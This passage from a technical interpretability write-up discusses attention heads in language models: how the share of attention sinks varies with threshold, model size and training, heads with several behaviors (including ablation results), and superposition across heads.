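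Whether larger models appear to have more sinks depends on the threshold. Gu and colleagues found sinks even in a model with 14 million parameters, and larger models tended to have more in only one of the five model families they examined. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues used a threshold of 0.8 and found a clear increase with size in Llama 3.1, from 46% of heads in the 8B model to 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model. When 99% of heads in an 8B model already pass the lower threshold, the share can rise by at most one percentage point in a larger model.

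The share also depends on the amount of training. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter design on 200 billion tokens instead of 100 billion, the share rose from 46.0% to 63.3%. A difference between two models of different sizes may therefore be due to the amount of training rather than size, though this is less of a problem within a family such as Llama 3.1.

Attention sinks recur across model size, tuning and domain even though they have nothing to do with the task. The same may be true of late and constant heads, but the results for sinks don't prove it, because a constant head that attends to four labels isn't a sink.

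The shares also don't show whether the same heads rest before and after tuning. Mistral's 9-point drop means at least 9% of its heads changed category, but in a model whose total stayed the same, equal numbers of heads could have moved into and out of the category.

Single-answer heads have no equally obvious counterpart in ordinary text. The closest may be a kind of induction head that Luger and colleagues found in Claude, which matches the first item of one list with the first item of another. It responds to an item's position in a list regardless of the item's content, as a single-answer head would have to. But it needs an earlier list to match, and the Chinchilla and Llama 3 prompts contained only one list.

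### One head with several behaviors

The same head can behave differently in different texts. One head in Gemma 7B's first layer attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the first token. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues compare it to an "if-else" statement. The apostrophe has the longest value vector and the first token has the shortest, so the head's output is large after an apostrophe and small elsewhere. On prompts without apostrophes, the head would look constant.

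One head in a small transformer with four layers and no MLPs had more varied attention patterns. Researchers sorted about 5 million of them, taken from web text and code. Most often, the head attended to a few previous tokens. Elsewhere it attended to the markers at the beginning or end of the text, continued a sequence that had occurred earlier, or matched the indentation of lines of code. Many patterns fitted none of these descriptions.

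The researchers tested whether the model needed these behaviors by forcing the head to rest at the one position where it mattered. The table gives the share of prompts on which the model still predicted the right next token.

| Behavior at that position | Head intact | Head forced to rest |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing an earlier sequence | 93% | 25% |
| Matching indentation | 100% | 4% |
| Attending to previous tokens | 100% | 80% |

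Forcing the head to rest at other positions had little effect. The same head was therefore necessary for three different things, though a researcher who saw it only at the end of a prompt might have called it just a late head.

Luger and colleagues found a similar case in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Earlier research had identified an early-layer head that helps measure line length by attending from one newline to the previous one. In ordinary text, the head also attends from the second half of a split word to the first ("ability" to "interpret") and from the end of a year to its beginning ("776" to "1"). The three behaviors form separate clusters in the head's queries, keys and outputs. In the last two, the head attends to the token just before, so it would look like a previous-token head on some texts and a newline head on others.

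What look like several behaviors can also turn out to be one. None of the texts that most activated the answer selection head described earlier were multiple-choice questions, and the head's queries and keys formed a single cloud. The features that mark a correct answer and those that mark other relevant content are almost unrelated in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix maps them close together. The researchers' best guess is that in every case the head finds the content that is about to come up again and copies it. They aren't fully convinced, partly because they can't yet describe this behavior precisely enough to test it.

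The attended token can be misleading, as with another head in the same study. In a text about a trip to Zambia, this head attended strongly from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had written information about Zambia at the position of the "a", and the later head was responding to a country that didn't fit. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

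The same could be true of late heads. The colon after "Answer" means little by itself, but earlier heads may have written information about the options there. If so, a late head that seems to attend by position might be attending to that information, and its attention should change when the information does. One could test this by replacing the residual stream at the colon with the one from a prompt in another format, while keeping the tokens unchanged.

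A simple first step would be to measure how often the shortlisted heads behave on ordinary text as they do on multiple-choice prompts. A late head that meets Voita's 90% criterion on web text is a positional head, whereas one that attends to recent tokens only at the end of a question must be responding to something about the question.

### One behavior spread over several heads

The opposite problem is attention head superposition, which may explain Chinchilla's single-answer heads. Luger and colleagues write that they know of no confirmed example in a real large language model. They would count a behavior as an example if it were hard to interpret in any single head but clear when a few heads are viewed together.

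A head with several behaviors isn't evidence that any of them is spread across multiple heads. A head can write in many directions, so later components can tell its behaviors apart without help from other heads. An MLP neuron, by contrast, writes along a single direction, so if it has several meanings, the model needs other neurons to distinguish them.

Several methods try to avoid both problems by breaking an attention layer into a larger number of simpler units. Sorting these units instead of heads might give cleaner types, but it could also create new ones. In the existing methods, each unit writes along only one direction, so a head that copies many tokens is split into many units. A correct-label head writes a different vector for each of the four letters, so it could be split into four units that each raise one fixed letter. These would look like single-answer units even though the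 original head attended to the correct option every time.
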